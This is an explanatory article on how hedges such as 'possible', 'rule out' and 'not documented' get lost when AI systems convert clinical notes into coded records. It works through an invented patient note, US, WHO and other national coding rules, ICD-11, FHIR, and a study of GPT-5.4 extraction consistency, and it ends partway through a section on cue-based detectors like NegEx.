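# Preserving uncertainty and hedges when AI converts text into categorical records

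## What a hedge says and how a record loses it

A categorical record is a database entry that takes one of a fixed set of values, such as a diagnosis code, a yes/no flag or an event type. Hospitals, police forces and research groups create these records from ordinary prose because computers can count and sort codes far more easily than sentences. Trained staff used to do most of this work, but large language models, the systems behind common chatbots, now do a growing share.

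The prose is full of hedges, which are words or phrases such as "possible", "may" or "cannot exclude" that weaken the writer's commitment to a statement. In medicine, these words guide what happens next. A possible diagnosis may call for another scan, while a definite one may start treatment at once (Du, Lu and Qu, 2026, *Possible or Definite?*). Collapse is the error of recording a hedged, conditional or attributed statement as definite. Over-hedging is the opposite error of recording a definite statement as uncertain.

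### One note, two tables

Consider an invented clinic note about a 72-year-old woman:

> Fell at home yesterday, cough for three days. Fever of 38.6 °C. Possible pneumonia at the right base. Rule out pulmonary embolism, CT booked. Rib fracture ruled out on X-ray. If her blood pressure drops, treat as sepsis. Mother had breast cancer.

A pulmonary embolism is a blood clot in the lung, and sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Suppose the clinic's database has seven yes/no columns, and a crude system enters "yes" if a condition's name appears in the note and "no" if it doesn't.

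| Condition | Recorded value |
|---|---|
| Fever | Yes |
| Pneumonia | Yes |
| Pulmonary embolism | Yes |
| Rib fracture | Yes |
| Sepsis | Yes |
| Breast cancer | Yes |
| Diabetes | No |

Only the fever entry is right. The woman's record now lists five conditions that no doctor has diagnosed in her, and it marks diabetes as absent although nobody ruled it out. A well-designed system stores a status field with each label, the person it applies to, and the words that support it.

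| Condition | Person | Status | Words in the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fever | Patient | Present | "Fever of 38.6 °C" |
| Pneumonia | Patient | Possible | "Possible pneumonia" |
| Pulmonary embolism | Patient | To be checked | "Rule out pulmonary embolism" |
| Rib fracture | Patient | Absent | "Rib fracture ruled out" |
| Sepsis | Patient | Conditional | "If her blood pressure drops" |
| Breast cancer | Mother | Present, in the past | "Mother had breast cancer" |
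| Diabetes | Patient | Not documented | (none) |

Few working systems ignore status entirely, but the error from doing so can be calculated. *ClinicalBench* (2026), a test of question answering over hospital records, counts the conditions mentioned in its notes and gives the status an automatic classifier assigned to each. The classifier labelled 11.2% of the mentions absent, 2.4% possible, 1.8% historical and 0.3% conditional or hypothetical. A system that treats every mention as present can therefore be right about at most 84.3% of them, however well it finds them.

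A vendor's overall score can hide errors on "possible" because "possible" makes up such a small share of the total. On that mix, a system that handled every "no fever" correctly but turned every "possible" into "yes" would lose only 2.4 points. The mix also depends heavily on the kind of text. Chapman, Chu and Dowling (2007) tested ConText, an early rule-based method for reading status, on 90 emergency department reports in which 773 of 1,620 conditions, nearly half, were negated.

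### The kinds of epistemic status

Epistemic status is whether a text presents a statement as established, probable, possible, denied, to be checked, conditional, or claimed by someone. The fever in the note is established because the doctor measured it and wrote it down without qualification.

A denied condition is one that the text presents as absent, often but not always with a word such as "no" or "without". In *Geriatric syndromes extraction from discharge summaries*, Guellil, Andres and colleagues (2026) instruct annotators to mark weight loss as negated when a daughter reports that the patient "has been maintaining weight", a phrase that a search for negative words would miss.

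Du and colleagues distinguish degrees of doubt between presence and absence. They call a condition probable when the wording makes it more likely than not ("likely", "suspicious for"), and possible when it is only one reasonable reading of the evidence ("may", "cannot exclude"). A separate level covers matters the writer could not settle, with cues such as "unclear" and "difficult to assess". The boundaries between these levels are blurry. In *ClinicalBench*, the classifier's most frequent mistake was to mark a condition as possible because "likely" or "concerning for" appeared nearby, when physicians considered the condition present.

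A condition that still has to be checked has no such place on the scale. "Rule out pulmonary embolism, CT booked" is an instruction to look for a clot. It implies that somebody thought a clot worth looking for, but the doctor has not asserted whether there is one. Du and colleagues call this a non-asserted evaluation target. The guidelines of Guellil and colleagues have a similar value, "referral", for a patient whom a doctor sends to a dementia clinic before anyone has diagnosed dementia.

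The sepsis line is conditional, meaning that it becomes relevant only if something else happens. Researchers label such sentences differently. *ConText* treats the fever in "Patient should return if she develops fever" as hypothetical. *ClinicalBench* lists "if" as a cue for conditional. Guellil and colleagues put "if" statements under "implicit mention", together with risks and relatives' illnesses. *BRIDGE* (2025), a collection of clinical tests for language models, uses definitions from an older shared task. In these, a problem is "conditional" if the patient has it only under certain conditions, such as breathlessness on stairs, and "hypothetical" if the patient may develop it later. A score for "conditional" statements therefore means little without the definition used.

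Attribution is the part of a statement that shows whose claim it is, as in "the complainant alleges". It is also common in medical notes. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined an AI-drafted note that included the phrase "which she believes are related to her thyroid condition". This wording attributes the claim about the cause to the patient without committing the doctor to it.

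A note that a patient's mother had breast cancer is a definite statement about another person. Many label sets put "someone else" in the same list as "possible" and "absent". If a doctor writes "her mother may have had breast cancer", a system that can choose only one label has to drop either the uncertainty or the fact that the statement is about the mother. *ConText* avoided this problem by recording negation, time and person as separate features.

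### "Rule out" and "ruled out"

"Rule out" and "ruled out" differ by a single letter but mean different things. ACDIS's *Q&A*, advice from an American association for specialists in clinical documentation, explains the difference with a heart attack (myocardial infarction, or MI). A patient admitted with "R/O MI" ("rule out MI") has a possible heart attack that the doctors mean to investigate. "MI ruled out" means that tests found no heart attack. In the five-level scheme of Du and colleagues, "ruled out" is a cue for certain absence, the least uncertain level, and "rule out" belongs to the most uncertain.

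People easily confuse "rule out" with "ruled out", partly because "R/O" doesn't show the tense and partly because even people who know the difference write loosely. *Don’t be Uncertain about Uncertain Diagnoses*, by the physician Erica Remer in RACmonitor, lists both "ruled out" and "yet to be ruled out" as phrases that express uncertainty. The official US guideline it quotes has only "still to be ruled out". Thailand's coding guidelines advise doctors against writing "rule out" as a diagnosis at all, according to *Coding rules for uncertain and “ruled out” diagnoses in ICD-10 and ICD-11* (Atolagbe, Romano and colleagues, 2024).

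Record software can introduce the confusion before any AI reads the note. ICANotes' *Rule Out a Diagnosis*, a help page for a commercial record system, describes a checkbox labelled "Rule Out (r/o)" that clinicians should use for a diagnosis they are considering but have not confirmed. When they tick it, the finished note prints "(ruled out)" beside the diagnosis, and the status carries forward into later notes. A doctor who ticked the box for the woman's pulmonary embolism while waiting for the CT would produce a note that appears to exclude the clot. A language model that read this note correctly would record "absent", even though the clot had not been excluded.

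"Not ruled out" usually means the condition is still possible. A keyword search for "rule" or "ruled" cannot distinguish between "rule out", "ruled out" and "not ruled out". Recording "rule out" as "absent" removes the evidence that anyone was worried about a clot, while recording "ruled out" as "present" wrongly adds a broken rib to the woman's record.

### Silence and denial

A clinic note may not mention diabetes because nobody asked, or because the answer is in another hospital's files. The right value in the table is "not documented", but a careless conversion records "no".

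Pissarra and Souza (2026), in *Generated Context versus Governed State*, a position paper from a health-software company, use allergies to show why the difference matters. "No allergies documented" may mean that nobody asked. "Patient reports no allergies" is a denial by the patient, a negative allergy test is an observed absence, and an allergy list in an inaccessible system is a fourth case. They argue that the four cases authorize four different clinical actions, and that a system which prints "no known allergies" for all of them erases a safety distinction. They report no experiment, but their argument hardly depends on one.

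The design of databases makes this mistake likely. A contributor to *Negative information in OMOP CDM*, a forum thread about a widely used layout for health data, remarks that insurance claims record only what is present and that hospital records tend to do the same. A missing row can therefore mean either that the doctor looked and found nothing or that nobody looked. A record can also leave out a diagnosis that an earlier note hedged. Remer describes a patient whose last progress note lists an uncertain diagnosis that the discharge summary omits. The doctors have neither confirmed nor excluded the condition, but a system that reads only the summary has no evidence that it ever came up.

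### Doubt in the text, doubt in the model, and the facts

Source uncertainty is the doubt a writer expresses in the text. Model confidence is the AI system's estimate of how likely it is to have read the text correctly. Both are separate from whether the statement is true.

Take the pneumonia again. A good model reads "Possible pneumonia at the right base" and assigns a probability of 0.99 to the label "possible", leaving 0.01 for all the other labels together. It has every reason to be that sure, since the word is right there. But the 0.99 is the probability of a label given the note:

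P(label is "possible" | note) = 0.99

The probability that the woman has pneumonia is a different quantity from the 0.99. The doctor might put it at 20% or 40% if asked, and the 0.99 is compatible with either estimate, whether or not she actually has pneumonia.

A single database column called "confidence" can confuse the model's confidence in its reading with the writer's confidence in the diagnosis. If a model correctly reads a hedged mention of pneumonia but records "pneumonia, 0.99", someone who finds that entry will naturally conclude that pneumonia is nearly certain. Conversely, if a smudge on a scanned page leaves a model unable to tell "no fracture" from "new fracture", its confidence is low even though the radiologist who wrote the line had no doubt. Sending only low-confidence cases to a human reviewer therefore does not protect hedges, because a model can be highly confident both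 when it correctly identifies a hedge and when it misses one.

The labelling guidelines of Guellil and colleagues separate the two kinds of doubt. Annotators choose "suspected" when the document's writer is unsure, as when a psychiatry team suspects dementia and a scan is pending. They choose "low confidence" when they themselves are unsure that the words support the label. In one example, a letter about a patient plainly attributes hallucinations to delirium. Hallucinations are rare in delirium, so the annotator marks "low confidence", but does not mark "suspected" because the letter's writer stated the diagnosis without expressing doubt.

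Suppose the woman's CT shows the next day that she did have pneumonia. "Possible" is still the correct record of the first note. A system that had changed that entry to "present" would have misreported the note, even though it guessed the disease correctly. Pissarra and Souza would add the CT result as new evidence and mark the old entry as superseded, so that an auditor can still see what the doctors knew on each day.

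### Where the hedge drops out

A hedge can disappear before anyone begins to extract data. Many clinics use AI systems that listen to a consultation and draft the note. Guo and colleagues compared 314 sections of such drafts with the versions that clinicians signed. Of the 713 edits they coded, 29 (4.1%) changed how certain a statement was. Clinicians changed "due to" to "likely due to", and "no retinal or optic nerve disease" to "no obvious retinal or optic nerve disease". In another note, they rewrote the plan to make clear that atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, had not been confirmed. The researchers did not have the recordings, so it is unclear how often the AI dropped a hedge that the doctor had spoken and how often the doctor reconsidered later. When Du and colleagues had three language models summarise or rewrite clinical texts, the models' most common distortion was to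 remove the hedge outright. If the extraction system receives only the rewritten text, no later step can recover the hedge.

During extraction, a system finds each condition and gives it a status, a task known as assertion detection. *ConText* shows why mistakes at this step tend towards certainty. By default, the program marks every condition as affirmed, recent and belonging to the patient. It then searches the sentence for listed trigger terms such as "denies", "if" or "mother", works out how far each one reaches, and changes the value for the conditions within that reach. A term such as "but" ends the reach early, so in "She denies headache but complains of dizziness" only the headache is negated. If a trigger is missing from the list, as "denying" was, the condition keeps its default values, which amount to a definite statement about the patient. Language models do not work from such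 lists, but a database that records conditions as "present" by default will also err towards certainty.

Sometimes the system has no correct label to choose. *ConText* in its 2007 form could mark a condition as affirmed or negated but not as possible, so it had to record the woman's pneumonia as one or the other. More recent label sets have smaller gaps. *Beyond Negation Detection* (2025) gives a prompt in which a language model must choose among present, absent, hypothetical, possible and associated with someone else. "Rule out pulmonary embolism" fits none of these well. Some record standards do allow for doubt. FHIR, HL7's standard for exchanging health data, has a status field whose values include "provisional" and "refuted".

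Even a correct status can be lost if a later user never looks at it. In the OMOP layout, as UCLH CRIU's *Alchemist / Critical Care* documents it, each extracted term has a text field of up to 2,000 characters for its modifiers and a one-character flag called "term_exists", described as useful for quick querying. Under the rule in UCLH CRIU's *NOTE NLP*, the flag is false if the term is negated, conditional, something to rule out, about another person, or of very low certainty, and true if there are no modifiers. In the invented note, the pending embolism and the excluded fracture would both be flagged false. The possible pneumonia would presumably be flagged true, like the fever, since uncertainty makes the flag false only when certainty is very low. The modifiers still record these differences, but a researcher in a hurry will query only the flag and miss them.

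Recording a hedged finding as definite is not always a mistake. *Deep Learning Approach for Negation and Speculation Detection* describes a system that flags important findings in radiology reports. Its designers chose to treat a speculative finding as positive if it might be a real abnormality, so that a clinician would get an alert and decide. Billing rules can also require this. If the woman had been admitted to a US hospital and discharged with her pneumonia still "possible", the coder would have to record pneumonia as if it were established, Atolagbe and colleagues explain, whereas for an outpatient visit the coder would record her symptoms. "Pneumonia: yes" can therefore be correct on a hospital bill and wrong in a research database that draws on the same notes. Whoever builds the conversion has to know which kind of record they are filling, and should store the original "possible"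 in either case.

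## Deciding what an uncertain statement should become

Official rules already determine how to code a hedged diagnosis for billing. US clinics and hospitals code diagnoses in ICD-10-CM, the American version of the World Health Organization's (WHO's) International Classification of Diseases. Federal law requires them to follow the *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting* (2026) from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid, and NCHS, the government's health statistics office. The current edition, which took effect on October 1, 2026, treats the same hedge in opposite ways depending on whether the patient stayed in hospital.

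### The American rules

Under Section IV.H, outpatient coders may not code a diagnosis that the doctor labels "probable", "suspected", "questionable", "rule out" or "working diagnosis". Instead, they record whatever is certain about the visit, such as a symptom or an abnormal test result. Inpatient coders follow Section II.H for the principal diagnosis and Section III.C for the others. If a diagnosis is recorded as "possible", "likely" or "still to be ruled out" when the patient leaves, they must "code the condition as if it existed or was established".

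The inpatient rule covers only the diagnosis as it stands at discharge. "Rule out pulmonary embolism, CT booked" was written on the first day of the invented patient's illness. If she is admitted and the CT excludes the clot before discharge, the coder records no embolism, but if she leaves with the clot "still to be ruled out", the coder records one. Software that codes each note as it arrives cannot apply this rule, because on the first day nobody knows which doubts will remain at discharge.

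HIV, Zika, COVID-19 and influenza from an identified virus are exceptions. Hospital coders record these infections only when a clinician has confirmed them, and for "suspected" or "inconclusive" COVID-19 they code the signs and symptoms instead. CMS and NCHS count an infection as confirmed when the clinician states that the patient has it, even without a positive test. Throughout the code set, a clinician's statement that a condition exists is enough to code it, whatever criteria the clinician used, so a coder, like a model that reads status, records what the text asserts.

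Several words that look like hedges have rules of their own:

- **"Borderline"** does not count as uncertain. Coders in every setting record a borderline condition as confirmed, unless the classification has a separate entry for it, as it does for borderline diabetes.
- **"Either/or"** diagnoses at the end of a hospital stay both get codes, as if the doctor had confirmed both. "Pneumonia or pulmonary embolism" therefore puts two diseases on the record of a patient who probably has one.
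- **"Impending" or "threatened"** conditions that never happened get a code only if the classification lists them in that form. Otherwise the coder records the underlying condition.
- **"With"** in the classification's index stands for a presumed cause. Coders link the two conditions even if no doctor did, unless the record makes clear that they are unrelated or another guideline requires a documented link.

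If it's unclear whether a hurricane directly caused an injury, the rule is that the coder assumes it did.

A system that maps every word that sounds uncertain to "possible" will break most of these rules. A system also needs a way to return no code. CMS and NCHS give no default code for "urosepsis", a vague term that doctors use for different things, and require the coder to ask the clinician what they meant. They also tell coders to ask the clinician in many other cases, such as when two parts of the record conflict. Software that can't ask the writer will have to guess in all these cases.

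### The same diagnosis in other countries

Under WHO's ICD-10 manual, coders record a symptom, finding or problem when a diagnosis is only "possible" or "suspected". The one exception is the main condition, which is the one chiefly responsible for the patient's need for treatment or investigation. If it is still "suspected" at the end of care and no further information exists, the coder must treat it as established. The US inpatient rule extends this exception to secondary diagnoses.

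Atolagbe and colleagues compare this rule with national ones, using editions from 2014 to 2023. Suppose the woman's final diagnosis reads "Probable pneumonia", her fever and cough are in the notes, and the doctors suspect nothing else.

| Rules | What the coder records |
|---|---|
| US, outpatient | Fever and cough |
| US, inpatient | Pneumonia |
| WHO, ICD-10 | Pneumonia if it is the main condition, otherwise fever and cough |
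| South Africa | Fever and cough, whatever treatment she had |
| Australia | Pneumonia |
| Canada | Pneumonia, with the prefix "Q" for a diagnosis the doctor left uncertain |
| UK | Pneumonia, if the coder cannot get clarification from the consultant |

Small changes in wording change some of these answers. If the doctor writes "?pneumonia ?pulmonary embolism", an Australian coder codes the symptoms instead, because Australia treats one suspected diagnosis differently from several. A Canadian coder reports whichever diagnosis is listed first, still with the "Q". British coders may report a "presumed" or "probable" diagnosis, but if the doctor writes "likely", they code the symptoms, because they take the word to mean that the doctor is still choosing among several diseases. Atolagbe and colleagues find this distinction inexplicable, and most doctors have surely never heard of it.

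Canada makes an exception for newborns. Coders may not report "rule out sepsis" in a newborn as an unconfirmed diagnosis and must go back to the clinician. The reasoning is that no hospital would send a baby home without knowing whether it had sepsis.

### Should a coder record doubt as fact?

CMS and NCHS defend the inpatient rule on the grounds that the tests, observation and first treatment for a probable pneumonia closely match those for a proven one. Atolagbe and colleagues add that the rule lets a hospital collect the payment for the suspected diagnosis when a definitive test is missing or its result is late. A code for fever also wouldn't show why the woman spent four days on a ward. The rule is easy to apply because the coder doesn't have to judge how strong each hedge is, as a British coder must.

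The objection is that nobody who later reads the code can tell a suspicion from a finding. South Africa's standards are based on this point, since a qualifying word means that real doubt remained, and treatment does not remove it. CMS and NCHS also suspend their own rule for several infections that health agencies count closely, presumably because recording each suspicion as a case would have made the counts inaccurate.

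Canada's use of "Q" undercuts most of the argument for the American rule. Canadian coders assign the same pneumonia code, so the record still reflects the care the hospital gave, but they add a "Q" to show that the diagnosis is uncertain. The resources used in that care are a reason to give a probable pneumonia the pneumonia code, but not a reason to leave the code unmarked.

### What ICD-11 changes

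ICD-11, WHO's newer classification, lets every country add such a mark. WHO's *ICD-11 Reference Guide* has separate sections on unconfirmed, suspected and ruled-out conditions. The classification has stem codes, which can stand alone, and extension codes, which add detail to a stem code and can never come first. Two of the extension codes concern certainty, XY7Z for a "provisional diagnosis" and XY75 for a "differential diagnosis". A coder could record the woman's pneumonia as the stem code for pneumonia, followed by an ampersand and XY7Z.

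ICD-11 also improves the coding of excluded conditions. ICD-10 had codes for "observation for suspected" diseases that turned out to be absent, but the American version omits many of them and most other English-speaking countries discourage their use. In ICD-11 a coder can join a general "ruled out" code to the code of any disease. In an example from Atolagbe and colleagues, a suspected clot in the right leg that tests excluded is coded as QA02.Y/BD71.4 & XK9K, where QA02.Y means "ruled out", BD71.4 means a clot in a leg vein, and XK9K means "right".

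This notation creates a new problem because BD71.4 is also the code for a patient who does have a clot. A researcher who searches for that code anywhere in the record will find both groups, just as a keyword search for "fracture" finds "no fracture". Queries on ICD-11 data therefore have to check the whole cluster.

ICD-11 also doesn't settle what coders should do with uncertain diagnoses in general. It keeps the exception for the main condition, so "suspected acute cholecystitis" (an inflamed gallbladder) is still coded as cholecystitis, without the "suspected", if nothing further is known. Atolagbe and colleagues found no instruction for uncertain diagnoses that are not the main condition, and no definition of "provisional" or "differential". WHO describes extension codes as additions for users who want more detail, so they are optional. A pneumonia code without one may mean that the doctor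 was sure, or that the hospital doesn't use extension codes.

### Choosing a set of labels

Research databases, police files and product-feedback systems usually have no official coding rule, so the designer has to choose the labels. The smallest set, yes/no, can work if someone writes down whether "possible" is coded as yes or no and why, but the resulting entries do not show which of the original statements were uncertain.

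Adding a "not documented" option separates the unmentioned diabetes from the excluded rib fracture, but "possible pneumonia" still has no correct value. "Not documented" is wrong because pneumonia is mentioned in the note, and a positive or negative value is wrong because it is neither confirmed nor ruled out.

The 2010 i2b2 challenge, in which research teams competed to label medical problems in hospital notes, used six values: present, absent, possible, conditional, hypothetical and associated with someone else. The set has no "not documented" because systems label only problems that the text mentions. The six values fit most of the invented note well. The pneumonia is possible, the sepsis is hypothetical and the breast cancer is associated with someone else. "Rule out pulmonary embolism" has to go under "possible", which loses the instruction to look for it. The values also mix how certain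 a problem is with whose problem it is, and models assign some of them more accurately than others.

Five-level scales divide doubt more finely. A common one has the values definitely absent, probably absent, possible, probably present and definitely present. A radiologist's "likely" and "cannot exclude" then get different values, which matters if one leads to treatment and the other to a repeat scan. Du and colleagues instead grade how uncertain the wording is. That kind of scale needs a second field for direction, because "fever of 38.6 °C" and "rib fracture ruled out" are equally certain, but the first reports a finding as present and the second as absent. Neither kind of scale has an obvious value for attributed or conditional statements.

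Even a small set of categories can distinguish between kinds of uncertainty. For most diagnoses on a hospital claim, American coders must also report whether the condition was present when the patient was admitted. The main values are Y (yes), N (no), U (the documentation is insufficient to tell) and W (the clinician cannot determine it). A coder may be able to resolve a U by calling the clinician, but a W means the clinician has already considered the question and could not answer it. Many databases record both as "unknown", which loses this distinction.

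The same indicator can fail to preserve uncertainty that the diagnosis code drops. If a hospital discharges the woman with "possible pneumonia" and the symptoms behind the suspicion were there on arrival, CMS and NCHS require the coder to enter Y. The claim then reads "pneumonia, present on admission: yes". Both entries are correct under the rules, but together they make the diagnosis and its timing look certain.

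### Standards with a place for status

FHIR, the health-data standard, has a field called verificationStatus with six codes. HL7 defines "unconfirmed" as a lack of sufficient evidence that the patient has the condition, and places two narrower codes under it. "Provisional" means a tentative diagnosis still under consideration, and "differential" means one of a set of candidate diagnoses that usually exclude one another. "Confirmed" means that the evidence is sufficient, and "refuted" means that later evidence has ruled out the condition. "Entered-in-error" marks a mistake in the record rather than a diagnosis that doctors considered and rejected.

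In these terms, the woman's pneumonia is provisional and her rib fracture is refuted. The embolism is unconfirmed, though even that overstates its status, since nobody has yet offered it as a diagnosis. The instruction about sepsis doesn't belong in the field because it's part of a plan. Insurance claims could use the same codes. The Kenya eClaims FHIR Implementation Guide's *Condition Verification Status Code System* (2026), an early version of a national claims format, lists all six.

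A designer who moves data between FHIR and ICD-11 should not assume that a word means the same thing in both. Atolagbe and colleagues suggest using ICD-11's "differential diagnosis" for weak suspicions, such as those doctors express with "possible" or "unlikely". In FHIR, "differential" does not indicate a weak suspicion. A "possible pneumonia" recorded with no alternative diagnoses would be differential under their proposal but provisional in FHIR.

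SNOMED CT, a large international vocabulary of clinical terms, records status in an attribute called finding context. Its values include "known present", "known absent" and "known possible", and separate attributes record whom the finding concerns and when. This separation avoids the mixture in the i2b2 set. However, a SNOMED CT finding stored without any context means by default that the patient has it now, so a conversion that stores only the finding's code records the finding as definitely present. The same default made early rule-based systems err towards certainty.

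Security analysts exchange reports about cyberattacks in a format called STIX. A STIX object can include a value from 0 to 100 for how confident its creator is that the data are correct. This works when the analyst who wrote the report also creates the object. If an AI system creates it from the analyst's prose, the system may enter its confidence in its extraction instead of the analyst's confidence in the claim, and "possibly the work of a state-backed group" could be shared with a confidence of 98.

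### How consistently models apply three values

Murin (2026), in *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction*, tested what happens when models must distinguish a matter denied in a text from one that isn't mentioned. Models labelled discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV, a collection of de-identified records from a US hospital, without an intermediate summary or rewrite. For each note, they filled in 17 flags, such as acute kidney injury, living alone and a palliative care consultation. The labels were "yes" for a matter affirmed in the note, "no" for one explicitly denied and "not documented" for one not mentioned.

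Murin wrote three prompts for the task. Prompt A contained an explanation in ordinary prose, prompt B contained an instruction to find the relevant words before choosing a value, and prompt C contained a separate question for each field. Murin ran each prompt on OpenAI's full GPT-5.4 model and the smaller "nano" version, at a setting that removes random variation in the answers. No human labelled the notes, so the study can show whether the answers agree with one another but not which are right.

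Its main measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The correction matters because most flags are "not documented" in most notes. If two prompts each answer "not documented" 90% of the time and "yes" 10% of the time, they would agree on 82% of notes by chance (0.9² + 0.1²). If they actually agree on 91%, kappa is only (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5.

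On 6,500 notes, the smaller model's answers to the three prompts produced 24,523 disagreements.

| Kind of disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| "No" against "not documented" | 68.6% |
| "Yes" against "not documented" | 29.4% |
| "Yes" against "no" | 1.9% |

The prompts almost never led to opposite answers. When Murin merged "no" and "not documented" into "not yes", 68.6% of the disagreements disappeared, leaving 7,688. That percentage necessarily matches the first row of the table, and merging any two labels would remove some disagreement. Kappa is a fairer test because it accounts for chance agreement. Murin calculated the median kappa across flags and pairs of prompts on 1,500 notes that both models processed.

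| Model | Three values | After merging |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.68 | 0.91 |

The larger model was more consistent than the smaller one only when they no longer had to separate denial from silence. At one point Murin attributes this pattern to the smaller model, arguing that the larger one rarely confuses the two values. But merging the values improved the larger model's kappa more, which suggests the reverse. Builders therefore can't count on a bigger model to solve this problem.

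The medians also hide large changes in individual flags. With the larger model, agreement between prompts rose by 42.1 points for cognitive impairment and fell by 39.7 points for acute kidney injury. Changing the model while keeping the prompt fixed had a greater effect than changing the prompt. The median kappa between the two models' answers to the same prompt was only 0.32 to 0.43, depending on the prompt, and rose to about 0.7 after merging.

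Part of the disagreement probably comes from the instructions themselves. The three prompts, which Murin describes as wordings of one scheme, draw the line between "no" and "not documented" in different places. For a patient with delirium and no known dementia, the model must enter "no" for cognitive impairment under prompt A, but may enter either "no" or "not documented" under prompt B. Under prompt C, it may enter "no" only if the note explicitly excludes the problem, and is warned not to infer this from the patient being clear-headed at discharge. Models that follow these instructions perfectly will therefore disagree. Murin had also revised prompt C automatically before the main runs to bring it closer to the other two, which cut the targeted disagreements from 547 to 75. Untuned prompts might well produce less agreement.

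None of the 17 flags has a value for "possible", and the prompts would treat a hedge differently. Under prompt A, the model should prefer "not documented" when uncertain. It could reasonably apply this to "possible kidney injury", and so record a suspicion the doctor wrote down as "not documented". Under prompt B, "not documented" is only for flags with no relevant text, so the model must record the same phrase as "yes" or "no". Murin did not measure how often either happened.

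One flag directly concerns doubt, recording whether the diagnosis was still unresolved at discharge (for example, "etiology unclear" or "workup pending"). It was among the four flags with the lowest agreement even under the study's best conditions, which used the larger model with merged values.

The models also chose the main reason for admission from 47 categories. When the cause was never identified, the prompts told them to choose a category for symptoms under investigation, "not the feared diagnosis". This in effect applies the American outpatient rule to inpatient notes, for which billing coders would code the suspected diagnosis. The small model used the general symptom category for 15.5% of notes with prompt C, 9.3% with prompt A and 5.1% with prompt B. Across all 47 categories, changing the prompt altered the larger model's choice on about one note in eight, while changing the model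 altered the choice on nearly half. Murin advises builders to keep the model version fixed and to repeat the comparison whenever it changes.

### More detail or more consistency

Each added label lets the record hold another distinction, but whoever does the labelling must then draw that distinction thousands of times. Murin's results show how badly this can go even with denial and silence, which seem easy to tell apart. The boundary between "probable" and "possible" is blurrier, so a five-level scale may well do worse, though Murin did not test one.

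However, agreement alone is a poor goal. If every prompt turned "possible pneumonia" into "yes", kappa would be perfect but every hedge would be lost. Small label sets look reliable partly because they leave out the hard cases.

The two kinds of loss are also unequal, because anyone can merge "no" and "not documented" later in a query, as Murin did, but separating them again requires returning to the text. This is a reason to store the finer labels and report the coarser ones, provided that users know which distinctions are unreliable. A builder can identify these by running two differently worded prompts on a few hundred notes and comparing the answers value by value. If the prompts often disagree on whether a flag is "no" or "not documented", the published figures for that flag should use only "yes" and "not yes".

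Murin also suggests asking about documentation in a separate field. The system would first record whether the note mentions diabetes, quoting the words as evidence, and then record how the note presents it. This separates two decisions that a single three-way flag combines, and the first is easy to check by looking for the quoted words in the note. The study did not test this approach. It also did not ask a model for a plain yes/no answer, since the merging was done afterward.

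Designers can also ask which distinctions somebody will act on. American coders need to know whether a diagnosis is uncertain but not how uncertain, so a single "possible" value is enough. A clinic that schedules follow-up scans may need two or three levels of uncertainty. A British coder needs to know whether the doctor wrote "probable" or "likely". Any reasonable scale of doubt would give both words the same value, so the record has to keep the doctor's words.

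### A record for one statement

The most useful design keeps what the text asserts apart from what a rule makes of it. Each statement gets its own row, which nobody later edits to suit a bill or a study. For the woman's pneumonia it could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Label | Pneumonia |
| Person | Patient |
| Status | Possible |
| Whose claim | Clinic doctor |
| Quoted words | "Possible pneumonia at the right base" |
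| Date | November 4, 2026, first clinic note |
| Rule applied | Labelling guide, version 2: "possible" before a diagnosis gives the status Possible |

The person and the claimant need separate fields. In "her daughter reports that she has diabetes", the patient is the person said to have diabetes, and the daughter is the claimant. The date field should identify the document as well as the day, because the American inpatient rule depends on whether a diagnosis appears in the final statement or in an earlier note. The last field names the version of the labelling guide, so that a change in the guide isn't mistaken for a change in the patients. If the system also stores the model's confidence, that number needs its own clearly named column.

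Billing codes and research flags go in a second table, where each row identifies the statements it came from and the rule that produced it.

| Purpose | Rule applied | Derived entry |
|---|---|---|
| Bill for a US clinic visit | US guidelines, October 2026, Section IV.H | Fever, cough |
| Bill for a US hospital stay, if the final diagnosis is still "possible" | US guidelines, October 2026, Section II.H | Pneumonia |
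| Canadian hospital data, in the same case | Canadian rule for a single unconfirmed diagnosis | Pneumonia, with "Q" |
| Study of established pneumonia | Status must be Present | Not counted |
| Follow-up list | Status is Possible or To be checked | Included |

To derive the hospital bill, the software first collects every statement about pneumonia from the stay and finds the one in the final diagnosis. If its status is Present, the software assigns the code as usual. If it is Possible, the software checks that the condition is not one of the infections that coders record only when confirmed, such as HIV or identified influenza, then assigns the code and writes "Section II.H" beside it. If it is Absent, there is usually nothing to code. If two final documents conflict, the software assigns no code and sends the doctor a question. The clinic bill needs more than one row because, under Section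 IV.H, the software codes the fever and cough instead of the pneumonia, and these come from separate statements.

If the CT later shows pneumonia, the radiologist's report adds a second statement with the status Present, and the first stays unchanged. The code on the hospital bill stays the same, but the rule recorded beside it is no longer Section II.H. The study of established cases now includes the woman.

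The rules also change, because CMS and NCHS publish a new edition every October. In 2019 they added "compatible with" and "consistent with" to the American list of uncertain terms. A hospital that had stored the quoted words in the first table could have searched for those two phrases and derived the codes again. If it had stored only final codes, it would have had to reread the notes to find the affected patients.

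Some statements never produce a billing code. "If her blood pressure drops, treat as sepsis" does not state that the patient has sepsis, so it stays in the first table with the status Conditional. It gets a row in the second table only if another use, such as an alert on the ward, requires one.

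## How accurately systems label the status of a statement

A status field is useful only if the system that fills it reads the text correctly. In direct labelling, the system receives the original text and outputs a status for each finding, without summarising or rewriting anything first. Builders can use lists of cue words, trained classifiers, language models fine-tuned for the task, or general language models that follow a prompt. Another invented line about the 72-year-old woman shows where each of these can go wrong:

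> Possible pneumonia at the right base with a 2 cm pleural effusion.

A pleural effusion is fluid around the lung. The doctor measured the effusion, so it is present, while the pneumonia is only possible. The system has to work out which part of the text the hedge applies to, called its scope.

### Cue lists and scope rules

Chapman and colleagues published NegEx, the best-known cue program, in 2001. It searches for phrases such as "no" and "denies" and marks a condition as negated if it appears within about five words of one. A separate list of pseudo-triggers covers phrases such as "no change", which contain a cue but don't negate a condition. NegEx has no category for doubt. It would find no negation in the example and leave both conditions affirmed, so the pneumonia would be recorded as a definite diagnosis.

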